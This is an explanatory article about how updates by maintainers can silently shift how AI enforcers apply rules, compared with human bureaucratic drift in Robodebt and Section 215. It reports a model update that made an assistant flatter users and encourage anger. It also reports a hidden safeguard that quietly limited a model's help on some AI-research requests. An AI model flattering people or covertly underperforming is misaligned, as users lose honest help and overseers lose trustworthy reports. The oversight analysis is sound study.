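# Detecting drift caused by the maintainers of AI systems: version histories and retraining

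## What is maintainer-driven drift, and why might records expose it?

Maintainer-driven drift is a gradual change in how an AI system applies a set of rules, caused by the people who update the system, when nobody with authority over the rules has changed them. It can arise wherever an institution uses an AI system to apply its rules to cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications or permits. Such a system is an AI enforcer. Its maintainers are the people who train, update, configure and host it, and they may work for the institution or for a company that sells the institution the model.

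Human bureaucracies can drift too, as when officials come to read an unchanged rule more strictly over the years. Drift may be easier to detect in AI enforcers because their maintainers can keep exact copies of every earlier version and a dated record of each update. Anyone with access can then run an old case through both an old version and the current one and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on what the records contain and who controls them.

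Maintainer-driven drift is a broader term than "behavioral drift," its closest equivalent in software research. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper about companies that build products on other firms' models, uses "behavioral drift" only for unintended changes that follow when a provider updates a model without changing its address. Maintainer-driven drift also includes intended changes.

### A permit office as an example

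A city might hand its decisions on marches, rallies and other public assemblies to an AI enforcer. Under a short rule, the enforcer may refuse a permit only where serious disorder is likely. An organizer submits a route, a date and an expected turnout, the police add a note, and the system returns a permit or a refusal with reasons.

The core of the system is a language model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as further training on additional data after the initial training, usually to fit the model to a particular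 task. For the permit office, the additional data might be two thousand past applications, each with the decision that a city lawyer thought right. Nobody can find the threshold for "likely" by reading the weights afterwards, because it exists only in how the model behaves.

The model also receives a system prompt, which is standing written instructions that come before every case. Here it would contain the rule and perhaps a page of guidance. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) places the weights inside the model and the system prompt outside it, in the configuration of the larger system, so maintainers can change either one separately. A snapshot is a fixed, saved version of the model. The city may never refer to a snapshot directly, because providers also offer aliases, which are stable names that they can point at a new snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026,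 for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol".

People make many choices in turning a written rule into model weights. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, developers may use a document of principles to generate artificial training examples, place it within the model's reasoning, or score the model's answers against it afterwards. Somebody has to decide which examples to keep and what score a borderline answer deserves. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its document of principles a constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that such language may obscure who has the power to shape the model's behavior and who answers for it.

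An idealized enforcer of the permit rule estimates the probability *p* of serious disorder and refuses a permit when *p* is greater than a threshold *t*. The word "likely" in the rule suggests a *t* of about 0.5. If the maintainers release five updates over eighteen months and each lowers *t* by 0.04, the threshold falls to 0.3. One update might add fine-tuning examples in which borderline marches are refused, and another might add an instruction to the system prompt to give due weight to police concerns. A march with a *p* of 0.35 would then be refused a permit it would have received before the updates, even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

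The organizer would see the same refusal if the maintainers changed something else. New training examples might raise the estimate for that march from 0.35 to 0.55 with the threshold still at 0.5, or the meaning of "serious" might widen to include blocked traffic.

### Four kinds of change

A rise in refusals does not prove drift. The city council may have amended the rule so that the office now refuses wherever disorder is possible, and the council's minutes would explain this authorized change. A change in behavior can also be a repair. If the office had been refusing every evening vigil because of a fault in how it handled times of day, the maintainers' fix would bring its behavior closer to the rule.

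An update can also have an accidental side effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The model began to validate users' doubts and encourage their anger. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules, explicitly discouraged such behavior both before and after the update. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be "fairly subtle". It was able to restore the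 previous version within days because it had kept a copy.

The remaining kind is a reinterpretation that nobody authorized. For example, after a bad riot, the permit office's maintainers might come to feel that "likely" should mean "a real possibility" and choose training examples to match. Bengio and colleagues define tampering as secret interference with a system's development, but a reinterpretation can happen in an open meeting where everyone thinks they are clarifying the rule.

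Maintainer-driven drift consists of accidental side effects and unauthorized reinterpretations. In practice, these overlap with each other and with legitimate changes. A maintainer can record a reinterpretation in the change log as a repair ("fixed under-refusal in high-risk cases") and believe that it is one. A side effect that somebody notices, likes and decides to keep becomes a reinterpretation without any further update. And if marches in the city really have become more violent, the rule may require more refusals, so separate tests are needed to distinguish drift from a proper response to new facts.

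### Why a digital institution might resist drift

The fullest case for optimism is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which asks whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could hold to one set of goals for millions of years, and concludes that this would be feasible. Part of the paper's concern is that somebody might lock in bad goals this way, but the same methods would protect a good rule.

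Their argument begins with the limits of written rules, which leave many hard cases open because their drafters could put only so much on paper. An AI system that has discussed a wide range of borderline cases with the drafters can answer one that none of them foresaw, so saving the system preserves an interpretation of the rule along with its text.

Digital storage can also be close to perfect. Suppose each copy of a single bit has a one-in-a-hundred chance of corruption over some period, and the copies fail independently. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The same method can protect computation. Several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result, and the work required for a computation of *w* steps grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*. If the institution then spreads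 its copies around the world, the remaining threats to the stored information, according to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, are a worldwide catastrophe and intelligent action.

They add institutional safeguards because exact storage alone cannot prevent drift. Error correction guarantees that the machine stores data and executes programs correctly, but it doesn't protect against changes that arise from correct processing, which includes learning. An enforcer that keeps learning about crowds and policing could come to treat "likely" differently without a single faulty bit. To guard against this, the institution can frequently reset its systems to states that it has tested thoroughly. Copies that have learned little can supervise copies that have learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution can start several fresh copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the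 facts, and have them compare conclusions.

William MacAskill, a philosopher, illustrates the last idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Its owners store its weights in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that the systems now enforcing the constitution still have their original goals. It would be as if Americans could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the Constitution meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

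Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the storage argument solid, along with a separate argument that a dominant institution could withstand disruption from outside. They are somewhat less certain that the institution's builders could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also assume far more capable AI than the permit office needs, though saving and reloading a model is possible with current technology. Their proposals aim to prevent drift, but the city can also use a reloadable original to detect it.

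There is a further reason to expect records to help, and it may be the strongest one. A human official's reading of a rule can shift with no outward event at all. A model with fixed weights, fixed instructions and fixed settings does not change like that. Its answers may vary somewhat from one run to the next, but for its treatment of the same file to shift lastingly, somebody must have altered the weights, the prompt or the software around them. Every episode of maintainer-driven drift therefore has at least one event behind it that a log could have captured. (A system that updates its own weights as it works would weaken this point, since no person need act each time.)

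### What the argument leaves to the maintainers

The safeguards look weaker when the maintainers make the change. Error correction preserves whatever version it receives, so after the fifth update the permit office holds several exact copies of a system with a threshold of 0.3. The arithmetic above also assumes that copies fail independently, but an update changes every copy at once, so they would all vote for the same wrong result.

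Resets help only if the tested state is older than the drift and the tests cover what drifted. Maintainers usually choose both the state and the tests. Suppose they adopt the version that followed the third update as their baseline, for the plausible reason that earlier versions had bugs. Each later reset then restores a threshold of 0.38, and nobody compares it with 0.5.

Supervision by the launch version is harder to evade. Given the file on the march with a *p* of 0.35, the launch version would grant the permit, and anyone with access could see the disagreement. But somebody has to prepare the file, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that a complex situation can be summarized in many ways, which may lead to different judgments. They propose briefing several copies differently and letting some of them comment on how to brief the others. That should catch a slanted summary much more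 often than a single run would, but it would not reveal a police report that the maintainers withheld from all the copies.

In a shorter version of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill adds that the views of the summoned founders would be "decisive". If the maintainers are free to overrule the original when it disagrees, or simply not to load it, its verdict is only advisory.

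None of this refutes *AGI and Lock-in*, which lists intelligent action among the remaining threats and considers an institution where loyal AI systems do all the essential work, with no human maintainers who might have ideas of their own. The paper claims that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift "that it wanted to", so the claim covers only drift the institution wants to eliminate. The paper also allows for an institution whose values depend only on certain people's decisions, and suggests this could be good if the decisions come from, for instance, democratic voting. A permit office with human maintainers resembles that arrangement, except that no voter gave the maintainers the role. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the claim about error correction but notes that a partly human group would still make some human errors.

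### Noticing, understanding and tracing

Copying and reloading can thus rule out decay as the cause of a change, which leaves human actions. Records may expose those actions better than a human office would, depending on whether people notice the change, understand what it consists of, and can trace it to a person and a reason. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, as a case from spring 2026 illustrates.

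Users of Claude Code, a programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the company's direct interface to the models. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers.

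Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish their reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. In the permit office, someone would have to notice that refusals were rising, or that two similar marches a year apart got different answers.

Finding the causes took longer, because the changes had reached different groups of users on different dates and together looked like a vague general decline. To isolate the prompt's effect, Anthropic removed lines from it and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The city would have a similar problem, because it couldn't tell from a count of refusals whether the threshold had fallen, the estimates had risen or "serious" had taken on a wider meaning.

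Anthropic traced the fault successfully because it had its own records and wanted to find the cause. It could attach a date and a motive to each change, such as shorter waiting times or less wordy output. It published no names, and few people would ask for them over a product fault. But an organizer whose march the city has banned would want to know who lowered the threshold and on whose instructions. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, points out that accountability normally rests on the assumption that whoever has to explain a system also decides when and how it changes. That assumption fails when an institution buys its model from a provider, and responsibility spreads over so many contributors that it becomes hard to assign to any of them, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The city would have to justify refusals caused by somebody else's update, using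 logs that the maintainers keep and could rewrite undetected unless the logs are tamper-evident.

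## How does drift in human bureaucracies come to light?

A city council that leaves permit decisions to human officials also has to trust people it can't fully watch. The council writes the rule, but the officials know each case better, and the council has no time to read every file. Political scientists study this situation with principal-agent models. In these models, a principal delegates a task to an agent and cannot perfectly monitor the agent's work (Magazinnik, 2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*). The principal may be a legislature and the agent a government department. Bureaucratic drift is the gap between the policy the principal intended and the policy the agent carries out.

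McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) argue that bureaucrats may depart from elected officials' wishes because the officials have limited resources for monitoring agencies. "Drift" is a slightly misleading name for this, because an agency can do it in a single decision. Models of bureaucratic drift usually assume an agent with preferences of its own, whereas drift caused by the maintainers of AI systems can also be accidental.

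### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to look for violations. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, for example through audits, hearings and field visits. With a "fire alarm", they leave most of the inspection to citizens and interest groups, who can use procedures set up by the legislature to examine the agency's decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or the legislature.

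Many scholars at the time thought that the US Congress neglected oversight, but McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it understandably preferred "fire alarms" (responding to complaints) to "police patrols" (looking for problems itself). A legislator on patrol spends much of the time checking files that have nothing wrong with them, and voters give no credit for that. A complaint comes from a constituent who cares about the outcome and will be grateful for help. The people who complain also do much of the work of finding the problem. And where a statute is vague, legislators learn from complaints what it means in particular cases, which its drafters may never have considered.

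The permit office shows why a patrol can miss a small shift. If the threshold for refusing a march falls from a 0.5 probability of disorder to 0.3, only marches between those values get a different answer. If those marches make up 5% of applications, a random audit of fifty files would include two or three of them on average, and each refusal would look like a defensible judgment call. But the organizers of those marches all know they were refused a permit.

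Organizers whose applications are refused don't know that the threshold has moved. One refusal looks much like another, and an organizer would need other people's files, including old ones, to see a pattern. Complaints are also more likely to reveal strictness than leniency. If the office became too lenient, no applicant would object, and shopkeepers who suffered from a violent march might blame the marchers. People who hear about the refusals and never apply leave no trace.

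Somebody also has to respond to an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers know a lot about the institutional mechanisms of political control but far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene. A legislator may want more oversight in general and still prefer that a colleague do the work. Those who do respond must decide whether to believe the complainant or the agency, which usually has more expertise. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, therefore derive conditions under which legislators can adapt to bureaucrats' expertise, and others under which delegating a decision amounts to abdicating it. They do not assume in advance that oversight works or that it fails.

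In practice the two methods mix. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) agree that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, and note that a fire alarm often prompts it. Both methods were used in the two cases below, but for years neither brought the drift to light.

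### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. Under the Social Security Act 1991, officials had to assess a recipient's wages fortnight by fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the reported figure was right or face a debt.

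Someone might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and then spend thirteen fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no wages. Averaging the earnings over the whole year assigns $1,000 to each of those fortnights, so the person appears to have concealed $13,000.

Officials recognized the legal problem before the scheme existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs the history from internal emails and testimony. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had proposed the scheme to the Department of Social Services, which handled the policy and the legislation. On November 7, 2014, a policy officer at Social Services wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he and his colleagues could not see how anyone would defend decisions based on it in a tribunal or court. On December 18, a lawyer in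 the same department gave formal one-sentence advice that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislative framework.

Nobody passed these conclusions to Human Services before the Christmas break. Two Social Services officers had attended meetings about the proposal in October. One later testified that the proposal had seemed laughable, and the other that it was bad enough to make him want to swear. Neither had let Human Services see his or her reaction.

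Human Services reported in its own planning document from December 2014 that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, based on an analysis of 866,857 customer records. On the checklist attached to the draft proposal, staff answered "no" when asked whether the scheme required legislation. The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that they had asked any of the department's lawyers.

The warning did not reach the cabinet. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later found that the February 2015 brief to the Minister for Social Services had acknowledged that legislation would need to change. The version that went to the cabinet's spending committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The committee approved it on March 25 as one of 51 proposals from the same portfolio. The anti-corruption commission concluded that a general manager at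 Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services by representing that the scheme would not involve averaging.

The scheme started as a pilot later in 2015. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in an Australian legal magazine. Recipients complained, newspapers reported the errors, and critics publicly suggested that averaging might be unlawful.

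In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. This police patrol, set off by a fire alarm, should have been able to find the 2014 advice, and the Ombudsman did receive it. During the inquiry, Social Services asked one of its lawyers a narrower question, whether officials could use averaging "as a last resort" when they had no other information about when a person had earned the money. The lawyer said yes, adding that the answer was general and did not consider any particular source of information. The department sent the Ombudsman both pieces of advice together.

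The Royal Commission found that the accompanying explanation falsely described the 2014 advice as being about a different proposal from the one the government had adopted. The department also withheld the instructions to the lawyer, which would have shown otherwise. The Ombudsman therefore had the critical document without the context needed to interpret it. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to.

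Human Services also contributed to the Ombudsman's report. When the Ombudsman's staff sent an outline for comment, one Human Services employee told colleagues that this was a chance to "effectively co-write the report". In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements.

Individual appeals came closer to exposing the problem. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled against averaging, and similar rulings followed. Human Services neither accepted the reasoning nor appealed, so its defeats stayed out of public view. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where they would have become public. The policy officer's memo of November 2014 had already included a comment that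 Social Services would not be able to let such debts "reach a tribunal".

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

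Establishing who had known what took much longer. A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. It reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission reconsidered after an inspector criticized how its commissioner had managed a conflict of interest. It heard witnesses in private over 35 days and reported in 2026, eleven years after the cabinet committee's approval. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six and cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions in its hearings were not admissible in a criminal court.

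### The secret meaning of "relevant"

Robodebt's victims at least received letters. In the American case, the people whose records the government collected heard nothing from anybody.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a counterterrorism law of 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for orders requiring businesses to hand over records. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From March 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". In May 2006, the government asked the court to make telephone companies give the National Security Agency (NSA) their new call records every day. Call records list which numbers called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anybody said.

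The government admitted that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists. Its lawyers argued that all the records were still relevant, because the NSA's method of tracing a suspect's contacts worked only on a bulk collection.

It had arrived at this reading in stages, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes. From late 2001 the NSA collected call records on the president's authority alone. In 2004 the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of data about Internet messages under a different provision, but only from channels that were relatively likely to carry messages of interest. The government's lawyers relied heavily on that decision in their 2006 memorandum, but they did not discuss whether it mattered that the telephone program had no such limit.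 They also did not discuss whether Section 215 covered records that did not exist yet, or whether the NSA could receive records that the statute assigned to the FBI.

A judge approved the application on May 24, 2006, in a ten-page order with no opinion explaining the decision. Collection continued without a break. No judicial opinion explained why Section 215 permitted the program until August 2013, more than seven years later.

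So a written record existed from the beginning, but the executive branch kept it classified. In the winter of 2005–06, Congress publicly debated how far to restrict Section 215 while government lawyers privately planned to base the program on it. When the section came up for renewal in 2010, members of Congress could read a classified paper about the program, but only in secure rooms and without their staff. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with the rest of the House.

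Police patrols, meanwhile, were frequent. The surveillance court renewed its order about every ninety days. A November 2006 order, summarized by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, required three NSA offices, including those of its inspector general and its chief lawyer, to carry out reviews at least as often. Official scrutiny also uncovered violations. In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that an NSA system was automatically checking incoming call records against a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of those numbers had met the court's standard of suspicion for a search.

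But the officials who checked compliance compared the program with the court's orders, which were already based on the broad reading of "relevant". The permit office's auditors would miss earlier drift in the same way if they used the version after the third update as their baseline.

The government's reading of the law became public on June 5, 2013, when the Guardian published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Six days later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. The order covered a division of the telephone company Verizon, and the ACLU was a customer, so it could show that the government had collected its records. Plaintiffs in an earlier surveillance case had lost in the Supreme Court because they could not show that the government was monitoring them.

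A district court dismissed the suit, but the Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the program. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed on May 7, 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, and called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The court reasoned that the statute tied relevance to a particular investigation, and that the word would exclude nothing if records counted as relevant because somebody might someday want to search them. It also rejected the argument that Congress had endorsed the government's reading by renewing the section, since many members had not known about that reading.

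It is debatable whether this was unauthorized drift. Many federal judges had approved the program, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw no evidence of bad faith. The appeals court suggested that it may have reached a different conclusion partly because it had heard both sides. Still, in principal-agent terms, Congress was the principal, and as a whole it had never had a fair chance to object. After the disclosure, Congress debated the program openly and passed a statute that, as the Board later wrote, took clear positions on the disputed issues.

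### What made exposure possible

Memos did much to reveal the drift in both cases, but only late, once outsiders could read them. Government lawyers had put their reasoning in writing, which showed that somebody had chosen a new reading and why. Some of the most important exchanges were never written down. In 2017 Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to help fix the scheme, and according to the Royal Commission the department paid the balance of the contract without receiving the final report. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish the report, the firm produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

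The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that address such gaps. It recommended that officials finalize draft legal advice within three months or document why they had not, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with any agency under investigation. It also called for standards on documenting important decisions and for the publication of first-tier tribunal rulings with significant legal conclusions.

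The most useful Australian memos came from colleagues who objected. Their objections failed at the time because they stayed within one department or got lost between two departments. In the American case, a contractor went outside the system. Drift is easier to expose in a human bureaucracy because many people must carry out a new interpretation of the rules, and any of them may object, keep a copy or talk. A few maintainers can change all of an AI enforcer's decisions with one update, so there may be far fewer potential witnesses.

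The difference in speed seems to come mainly from whether the people affected could tell that something was wrong. Welfare recipients could see that a debt was wrong, and their complaints made Robodebt a public controversy about eighteen months after it began. Telephone customers didn't know they were affected until the leak seven years on. Two cases cannot establish a general rate, but the contrast fits the fire alarm theory, which relies on affected people noticing a problem and complaining.

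Ending both practices took institutions with the power to demand answers, because complaints alone were not enough, and several of those institutions were ineffective. The Royal Commissioner named the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other bodies as checks that had not hindered the scheme, in a preface reproduced in *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Her own inquiry could compel evidence, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The American judges had less material, but the leaked order and the documents the government later released were enough for them to decide what the statute allowed.

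These cases probably make human bureaucracies look easier to check than they are. They can be studied only because they came to light, and nobody knows how many other reinterpretations never did. Both also began with an identifiable decision and a legal memo. When a hundred officials each become a little stricter over ten years, there is no such decision or memo to find. A legal duty to explain policy changes would not help much either, because none of the officials would think they had changed a policy.

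### Why nobody can rerun the old officials

Suppose the council suspects that its human officers now read "likely" more strictly than their predecessors did ten years ago. It can count refusals in the old files, but the marches were different then, and perhaps the crowds were too. It needs to know how the earlier officers would have decided today's applications.

The council could give a current file to a retired officer. But she has since lived through ten years of news, may know what the dispute is about, and can only guess what she would have thought ten years ago. If two retired officers disagree, the council can't tell which of them is closer to the old practice. It could instead give old files to current officers. That would be more informative, but the files contain only what somebody thought worth writing down, and an officer with a stricter reading might want facts that nobody recorded.

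Memory is a poor substitute for written records, even for those directly involved. The lawyer who wrote the 2017 Robodebt advice told the anti-corruption commission in 2025 that she had "a vague memory" of discussing the need for a legal basis, but could not recall the context. Another official sent investigators a photograph of an old notebook to help establish when a conversation took place.

When no one can observe how a rule used to be read, people have to argue about it. Judges on the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit tried to recover the ordinary meaning of "relevant to an authorized investigation" from earlier subpoena cases, a senator's 2006 speech, and the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of "investigate". Their case was persuasive, but the government disputed it, and the surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion.

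Rules that amount to arithmetic are a partial exception. Human Services could estimate the effect of averaging on 866,857 past records because anyone can repeat the calculation. Judging whether something is "likely" or "relevant" involves no formula that can be run again. A saved version of an AI enforcer could apply its old judgment to a new case, but human institutions have never had an equivalent.

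The table sets out the human record against which to judge that advantage. It measures time from the start of each practice.

| Case | Time to exposure | Channel of exposure | State of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 18 months to public controversy; more than 4 years to the end of the practice; 8 years to the Royal Commission's report | Complaints from recipients and press coverage, then legal challenges and a public inquiry | Written warnings from before the start; officials withheld context from the Ombudsman; some exchanges left no record |
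| Section 215 | 7 years to public disclosure; almost 9 years to the appeals court's ruling | A contractor's leak, then a lawsuit | Legal memorandum and court orders from the start, all classified; no judicial opinion explaining the reading until after the leak |

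## What do the version histories of AI systems record today?

To rerun an old application on an earlier version of the permit system, the city needs more than the model's name. The system's decisions depend on the model's weights, but also on the system prompt, safety filters, retrieved documents, tools, routing between models and numerical precision.

Suppose that over eighteen months the permit office's maintainers release five new sets of weights, edit the system prompt eight times and retrain a filter three times, each on a different day. A list of snapshots would show six versions, counting the original, but the office would have run seventeen different configurations.

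### What maintainers can change, layer by layer

Maintainers change a model's weights by training it further or replacing it. The provider can compare the old and new weights, but customers usually send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API) and see only the model name it returns. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, and an updated model gets a new ID. The surrounding software can still change, including the request router, the safety filters and the program that picks each word from the model's probabilities. If a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, Anthropic considers an update to this software the most likely cause.

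The system prompt is the easiest layer to check because it is ordinary text. If the maintainers add "give due weight to police concerns", comparing the old and new files shows exactly those words. The city can keep a full history of the instructions it writes, but not of any that a vendor adds before passing the case to the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes to their systems, does not measure system prompts because outsiders cannot inspect the ones in use. Some providers do publish changes to their written rules.

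Safety filters, also called classifiers, are smaller models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Retraining a filter can affect decisions as much as retraining the main model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. The company later rewrote the filter's rules, prepared new training examples to match, and retrained it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In its tests, biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, while the name "Fable 5" stayed the same. The permit office's maintainers could move a threshold in the same way, in either direction. Anthropic announced its change and gave reasons, but the announcement does not include the text of the old or new rules.

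Customers can often see that a filter has acted. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response that includes a refusal marker, a category such as "bio" or "cyber", and a short explanation, but no field for the filter's version. A customer who saved every response could see refusals become rarer but would need the announcement to learn why.

A provider can also design a safeguard that leaves no trace in the response. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it would, without telling users, limit Fable 5's effectiveness on some requests about building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The disclosure appeared in the 319-page system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

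After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. Its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. The permit office's maintainers might have a similar motive for hiding a filter meant to catch organizers who split one large march into several small applications.

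Many systems also search a collection of documents for each case and add relevant passages to the model's input. The permit office's collection might contain police bulletins, earlier decisions and news reports. A maintainer could add a bulletin about a riot, delete a decision that favored an organizer, or adjust the search so that the bulletin always comes first. Providers shape these collections too. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of its models whose web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record a smaller change on October 14, 2026, when one of its services for running AI agents began applying each customer's website restrictions to web searches.

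A change to the documents leaves a trace only if the system saves the passages it used in each case. Saving a link is not enough, because the page may change. An enforcer that searches the live web can start giving different answers even if its maintainers change nothing.

Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a map service or a police database. If a maintainer removes the tool that looks up an organizer's earlier, peaceful events, the model may see only the police note. Anthropic puts dates in the names of some tools, so a saved request shows which version the customer used. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let customers replace the whole list of tools mid-session, so a log must include the list at each step, not only at the start.

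Routing software decides which model answers a request. When a Claude model declines a request and another takes over, the response includes the name of the model that answered. Anthropic may then send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. It does not publish its default routing for each model. In a notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI said it planned to notify users of its Codex programming tool when security checks caused it to reroute them, so the rerouting had begun before the notifications existed.

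Finally, the same weights can run at different numerical precisions. Storing each number with fewer bits saves memory and money but requires rounding, so 0.7342 might become 0.75. This usually has little effect on most answers, though it could move a march's estimated risk from just under the threshold to just over it. Often only the company running the hardware knows the precision. Together AI, a hosting service, discloses that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Its competitor Groq runs the same weights without disclosing the precision, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

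### Why nobody can read a diff of the weights

Software developers routinely use version histories to find out who changed what. A source-code diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. If the permit rule were ordinary code, the first step in lowering the threshold might change one line from "refuse if p > 0.50" to "refuse if p > 0.46". A city councilor could see that the threshold had dropped, and the history would normally show who had changed it and when.

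A language model has no such line. DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the public update history of a Chinese AI company, notes that its V4-Flash model of July 31, 2026 had the same architecture and size as the preview version and differed only in the later stages of its training. Anyone with the weights of both versions could therefore subtract each weight in one from its counterpart in the other. For a large model, this would produce billions of differences. Reading ten billion of them at one per second would take more than 300 years and explain very little, because the effect of each weight depends on the others.

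The size of the diff is also an unreliable measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Converting a model to lower precision changes nearly every number in it but may barely affect its answers. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples of refused marches might change the numbers much less and reverse many more decisions.

Comparing the files shows only whether the weights changed. If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, and the city can look for the cause in another layer. If the hashes differ, the city has to run both versions on the same cases to see what the change did. It can also compare the training examples for each version, if somebody kept them, since people can read those.

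### One name, many models

Most customers identify a version by its name, but the same name can refer to different models over time. A program that requested "deepseek-chat" in May 2024 could send the same request in December 2025 and get a very different model. DeepSeek documented ten releases under that name between May 17, 2024 (V2-0517) and December 1, 2025 (V3.2). By April 2026 the name pointed to an eleventh model, and DeepSeek planned to discontinue the name in July.

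DeepSeek announced these changes, so a careful customer could have dated each one. The entries mostly list test scores and general improvements, and none mentions a change in how the model judges borderline cases. The first entry does show how an update can strengthen the effect of an unchanged instruction. DeepSeek had improved the model's ability to follow system prompts, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 63.9% to 77.6%. After that update, a permit office whose prompt mentioned police concerns might have started refusing more marches.

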